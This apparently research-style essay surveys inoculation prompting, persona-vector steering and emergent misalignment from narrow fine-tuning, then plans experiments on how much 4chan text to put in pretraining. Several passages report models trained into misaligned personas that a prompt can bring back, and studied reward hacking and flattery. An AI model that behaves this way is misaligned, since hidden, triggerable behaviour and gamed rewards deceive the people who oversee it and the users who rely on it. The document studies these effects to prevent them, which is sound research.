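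Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and the model learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the finished model answered in English, often still in capitals. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed almost no broader misalignment.

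Training changes a model's weights in proportion to how improbable the examples are under the model. If the prompt already makes a Spanish answer likely, training on Spanish answers does little to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. The prompt's wording has to describe the behaviour. A prompt of similar length and style that did not mention flawed code gave no protection.

The method also depends on what the model already knows. Tan's team first taught a smaller model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar attempt with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well. This supports the argument for exposure, since a prompt can confine a behaviour only if the model connects the prompt's words with that behaviour. A model that had never seen contempt might not know what "be contemptuous" means.

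In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method by training a model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies, with added instructions to be mean or harassing. Four of the five instructions made the model's replies less toxic than asking for good behaviour at test time did. More strongly worded instructions worked better, but asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not work.

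The researchers also tested reward hacking, flattery of users and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In most cases, instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training were better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. A developer can therefore screen candidate instructions without training a model on each one. But small changes in wording matter, since an instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced flattery much more than one to "respond as if" it was.

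### Where the protection fails

Inoculation leaves the behaviour in the model, where the inoculation prompt or similar prompts can trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on innocuous answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when the questions had the same format as the training examples. The team then added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples. In seven of ten runs, this cut the rate to 1% or less when the model was tested without the prompt, but the rate was close to 100% with it. Even when told never to adopt unexpected characters, the model called itself Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

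Misalignment spread less when the model learned from its own answers. GPT-4.1 was trained to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the team reused the prompt with other questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Training on written reasoning as well as answers also reduced the misalignment.

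These differences may explain why Anthropic had more success. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and reasons in writing. But they tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the figure does not measure how much misalignment might return when the prompt is used. Golechha's replication did not clearly reproduce the benefit. In one set of runs, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates on two misalignment tests.

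Preventative steering applies the same idea to a model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) find a direction in the activations, which they call a persona vector, for a trait such as malice, and add it during fine-tuning. Because the added vector already pushes the model towards malice, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The developer removes the vector before deploying the model.

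This method needs no wording, but it needs a direction that represents the trait and little else. If the direction also represents other things, the method could do the same damage as ordinary steering. Dubiński and colleagues cite a comparison by Kaczér and colleagues in which the simpler method of mixing in carefully chosen ordinary examples worked better than every other defence tested, including steering with an "evil" vector. Paulo and colleagues note that no method in that comparison prevented broad misalignment while fully preserving the narrow lesson.

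### What carries over to pretraining

Models see fine-tuning data at the end of training, and in these experiments bad examples often made up most or all of that data. Abuse in a pretraining corpus is diluted by other text from the start, and post-training follows it. Further training can also undo the effects of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues largely reversed the effect of 6,000 examples of insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. The fine-tuning results therefore overstate the danger of ordinary forum posts early in pretraining. They apply more directly to bad text near the end of training, where the stories of misaligned AI in Tice's study also did lasting harm.

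Dilution and correction give less protection when bad text appears in a distinct context. The effect then depends on the number of examples tied to that context, and even a small share of a pretraining corpus can contain millions. Later training on polite conversation may never include that context and may therefore leave the bad behaviour in place, just as Anthropic's chat training left much of the misconduct in agent tasks.

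Forum abuse comes with such a context, so a developer who upsamples it without labels could create a 4chan mode that most users never trigger. Li and colleagues tested their models on RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, neither of which imitates a 4chan thread. The low toxicity scores they found after steering or preference training may therefore not hold for the prompts most likely to bring the abuse back. Labels would give the developer a context to control, but the Hitler experiment suggests also testing prompts that only resemble the label.

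## How to choose the share of harmful text by experiment

Experimental design theory applies much better to whole pretraining runs than to the choice of individual documents. A developer who trains several models on different data mixtures is like a doctor testing different doses, where the mixture is the dose and the finished model's behaviour is the patient's response.

### Mixture experiments

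The shares of different kinds of text in a corpus add up to one, so raising one share lowers another. Statisticians call a trial under this constraint a mixture experiment, and have long used them to improve recipes for food and chemical products. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that choosing pretraining data has the same structure.

The usual model for these experiments is a Scheffé polynomial. If xᵢ is the share of source i, the expected response is

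E(Y) = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The equation has no separate constant because the shares sum to one. The coefficient βᵢ is the predicted response to source i alone, and βᵢⱼ shows how far the response to a blend of sources i and j departs from the weighted average of their separate responses. If Y is an error, a negative βᵢⱼ means that the blend's predicted error is lower than that average.

Mao and Du fitted such a polynomial to published results from RegMix, a project that trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of 17 sources. Scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code looked unhelpful on their own but lowered the prediction error when combined with web text. Supporters of exposure likewise think that forum abuse is harmful by itself but useful in a mixture.

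RegMix chose its mixtures at random. Mao and Du instead calculated an I-optimal design, which minimises the average variance of the predictions. Their design set most shares to 0, one half or 1. In simulations, it ranked mixtures as well as RegMix's design did, with about 25% fewer runs. That reduction is modest given that random designs had roughly 13 times the average prediction variance of the I-optimal design. This may be because ranking mixtures is easier than predicting their exact errors.

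Mao and Du also treated the fitted polynomial as the true response in their simulations. The design still beat the original when they assumed a simpler response without interactions, but they did not test it against a more irregular response. A developer studying abuse would not want a model trained on a corpus that is half 4chan, so they would have to restrict the design to a range such as 0% to 20%, with runs at both ends and in between.

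### Data-mixing laws

Developers more often fit a formula, called a data-mixing law, to small runs and use it to predict larger ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a law by Ye and colleagues that predicts the error on one kind of validation text as

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼrⱼ)

where rⱼ is the share of source j in training and the other symbols are constants estimated from small runs. As one source replaces another, this formula can only keep rising or keep falling, so it never puts the best share in the middle. A weighted sum of several such formulas can. Toxicity after post-training fell and then rose in Li's experiment, so a developer would need at least two of these terms, or a polynomial.

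These laws predict a model's errors on text, but a developer who adds abusive text cares about the model's behaviour. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more suitable tool, AutoMixer, which fits a separate model to benchmark results for each group of capabilities and then searches for the best data mixture under practical constraints. A developer could also use such a tool to predict toxicity after post-training.

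### Fitting a curve to the 4chan results

Li and colleagues published toxicity scores measured after DPO for five shares of 4chan text. The table lists them next to the values from a quadratic curve fitted by least squares.

| 4chan share | ToxiGen | Fitted | RealToxicityPrompts | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.86 | 39.46 | 29.67 | 29.75 |
| 5% | 33.91 | 32.42 | 19.85 | 19.45 |
| 10% | 27.45 | 28.33 | 13.02 | 13.74 |
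| 15% | 26.88 | 27.20 | 13.19 | 12.63 |
| 20% | 29.34 | 29.03 | 15.97 | 16.13 |

With p as the share in per cent, the curves are

ToxiGen = 39.46 − 1.705p + 0.0592p²

RealToxicityPrompts = 29.75 − 2.521p + 0.0920p²

and their minima are at 14.4% and 13.7%. The same calculation for supervised fine-tuning gives 12.8% and 12.4%, though toxicity then varies by only about two points over the whole range. Steering worked best at 10%.

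The best share therefore seems to depend on the post-training method, but the evidence is weak. The 10% for steering is the best of the shares the team tried, not the minimum of a curve. After DPO, the lowest measured RealToxicityPrompts score was also at 10%, nearly four points below the fitted minimum.

The curves are uncertain because each one fits three coefficients to only five points, which leaves little information about noise. If the quadratic form is right, a 95% confidence range for the best share runs from 12.4% to 16.1% on RealToxicityPrompts. On ToxiGen, the range starts at about 11% and has no upper limit. Fitting a parabola to only the results at 5%, 10% and 15% moves the minima to 13.0% on ToxiGen and 12.4% on RealToxicityPrompts. The shares are also approximate, since the published token totals imply that 4chan text made up about 22% of the mixture described as 25%.

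The curves also can't be used to predict results for larger shares. When rewritten as a Scheffé polynomial, the second curve predicts a score of 698 for a model trained only on 4chan, but the maximum possible score is 100.

The exact best share hardly matters. According to the curves, a share of 10% scores 1.1 points worse than the best share on ToxiGen and 1.3 points worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Finding a better share would also take many runs. Suppose that each published score is an average of two runs and that all the scatter around the ToxiGen curve is noise. A single run then has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, and a developer would need about 170 runs at each share for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.57-point difference between 10% and 15%. The 11-point difference between 0% and 10% is easy to detect, though.

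### How many runs to repeat

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much models vary by chance. It compared 150 models with one billion parameters, using 25 corpora and three pretraining runs on each. Each pretrained model was given the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order. The study measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests that used jailbreaks. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety training run for 19%.

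With one model per corpus, about half of the variation between corpora would be due to chance. If a developer instead averages the results of two separately pretrained models for each corpus, the corpus accounts for 49 / (49 + 51/2), or 66%, of the variation. Post-training one pretrained model twice raises the figure from 49% to only 54%. A second pretraining run costs much more, but it reduces noise that repeated post-training cannot. These percentages are rough because the 95% interval for the corpus's contribution runs from 12% to 70%. The corpora also weren't designed to differ in their share of abuse.

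The choice of test prompts also matters. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same corpus, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs. A developer who tested only a few jailbreaks could easily mistake random variation between runs for an effect of the data.

Other outcomes are less noisy. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, reports that language modelling is largely stable across runs. One or two runs may therefore be enough to measure prediction error, but not how a model responds to attacks.

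### What to measure, and how a cap changes the answer

A developer who measured only toxicity after DPO would choose about 14% and miss several costs. The experiment has to record at least four responses:

- **Behaviour after post-training.** This should include prompts that resemble the added text, such as forum threads, and refusals of harmless requests. Methods should be compared at equal damage to the model's writing.
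- **The base model's default.** This matters most if the developer publishes the weights.
- **General ability.** This needs repeated runs too, because Tice and colleagues could not tell how much of the small loss in their models was chance.
- **Behaviour after further fine-tuning.** The test should use both harmless data and data chosen to restore the behaviour.

The best choice can depend on which of these responses is measured. Sam and colleagues varied when they introduced their safety data. Introducing it early made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmless requests under ordinary sampling, but slightly more likely to refuse them with SafeBeam.

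One way to settle such conflicts is to minimise one outcome while capping another. Li's base models scored 31.15 on RealToxicityPrompts with no 4chan text and 46.08 with 10%, a rise of about 1.49 for each percentage point. The next table gives the largest share that each cap on this score permits, if the score rises in a straight line between those two points, and the fitted curve's prediction for the score after DPO.

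| Cap on the base model's score | Chosen share | Predicted score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No increase | 0% | 29.8 |
| 35 | 2.6% | 23.9 |
| 40 | 5.9% | 18.0 |
| 45 | 9.3% | 14.3 |
| No cap | 13.7% | 12.5 |

A cap of 40 cuts the share by more than half but keeps about two thirds of the improvement. The first few percentage points of abuse bring most of the benefit, while the default gets worse at a steady rate. A company that publishes its weights has reason to set a low cap, and can set a higher one if it keeps them on its own servers. The figures for 2.6% and 5.9% depend on the shape of the curve between 0% and 10%. The team tested only one other share in that range, so a new experiment should put more runs there.

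### A factorial design

An experiment that varied only the share of harmful text would not show whether toxicity or forum style produced the benefit, or whether labels and timing change it. Testing these factors one at a time can mislead, because the effect of one may depend on the others. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model. Adding a gate to the attention layers lowered the error by 0.019 in the plain model, but had almost no effect on average across combinations with the other changes.

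A factorial design varies all the factors together. For harmful text, it could have five factors with two settings each.

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Forum posts | Stories about AI |
| Content | Abuse or misconduct | Harmless text in the same style |
| Share of all tokens | 1% | 10% |
| Labelling | None | A marker saying whether the text is harmful |
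| Timing | Throughout pretraining | Second half only |

The added text would replace ordinary web text, so that every model trains on the same number of tokens. If the added text made up 10% of all training data but appeared only in the second half of training, it would make up 20% of that half. The total amount of added text would then stay the same when its timing changes. Sam's team did not keep this amount constant.

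There are 32 combinations, but Sengupta used a standard design that needs only 16. The experimenter codes the settings of each factor as −1 and 1 and runs only the combinations in which the five codes multiply to 1. The results show the average effect of each factor and how each pair of factors interacts, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Otherwise, the design can't separate some effects, a problem called aliasing. For example, it can't separate how labels change the effect of harmful content from a joint effect of kind, share and timing. Running more seeds doesn't fix this, but running some of the omitted combinations can.

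The effect of content matters most because it is measured by comparing harmful text with harmless text in the same style. If it were close to zero for forum posts, the benefit Li reported would probably come from adding a distinctive style rather than from the abuse. The interaction between content and labelling would show whether labels make harmful text more useful or only limit its damage.

Every run contributes to every comparison, so the design gives precise estimates for its number of runs. With two seeds per combination, or 32 runs, the standard error of each effect is 2σ/√32, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's result. If σ is 1.9 points, the standard error is about 0.7 points. Comparing two mixtures with two runs each would give a standard error of 1.9 points.

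A developer could also give each pretrained model several kinds of post-training, which takes little compute compared with pretraining. One version might use general preference data, and another might use preference pairs that target the unwanted behaviour. Comparing them would test whether better post-training makes exposure to harmful text unnecessary.

Testing only two shares of harmful text can't show whether the effect follows a curve. Once the factorial experiment has identified the useful factors, a second round could use the best combination of those factors and test shares such as 0%, 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 15%.

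### Cost and larger models

Each of Li's runs took at most 12 hours on 16 H100 processors, or 192 H100-hours. At that scale, the 32 factorial runs and four more with no added text would take at most about 6,900 H100-hours. That is about a third of the roughly 20,000 H100-hours it took to train each of Tice's 6.9-billion-parameter models. At Tice's scale, the whole experiment would take about 720,000 H100-hours and cost about 1.3 million dollars, based on Tice's figure of 35,000 dollars per run.

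It therefore makes sense to start with small models, but the best share may change with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that larger models should get a larger share of knowledge-rich text. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes two kinds of mixture law that include model size and the amount of data. In one, the mixture changes only the lowest error a model can reach. In the other, it also changes how quickly the error falls with scale, so the best mixture can differ between small and large models. Evidence that larger models learn rarer features suggests that the best share of abusive text will fall as models grow.

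Repetition can also distort small experiments. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small collection of Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the best mix for a 1.17-billion-parameter model. A trial with a sixteenth of the final training tokens missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points, because the trial repeated each article far fewer times than the full run would. When the team shrank the article collection by the same factor as the training run, the error fell to 10 points.

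Forum abuse could cause the same problem. Li's largest mixture contained about 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan text, but filling a tenth of a 500-billion-token corpus would take 50 billion. A developer with no other source would have to repeat the posts about nine times, and should use a smaller set of posts in the trial runs so that each post repeats as often as in the full run.

Mao and Du suggest including model size as a variable in the experiment, as industrial chemists do with temperature. Most runs could still use small models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in choosing which existing models to evaluate for *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They selected models by the information gained per unit of cost, and recovered nearly the same performance curves with about 20% of the evaluation budget.

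For harmful text, a developer might run the factorial experiment on one-billion-parameter models and then train larger models on three mixtures: no added harmful text, the share that worked best in the small models, and a third of that share. Two runs per mixture at Tice's scale would take about 120,000 H100-hours in total. If the smaller non-zero share did best, that would be evidence that larger models need a smaller share of harmful text.
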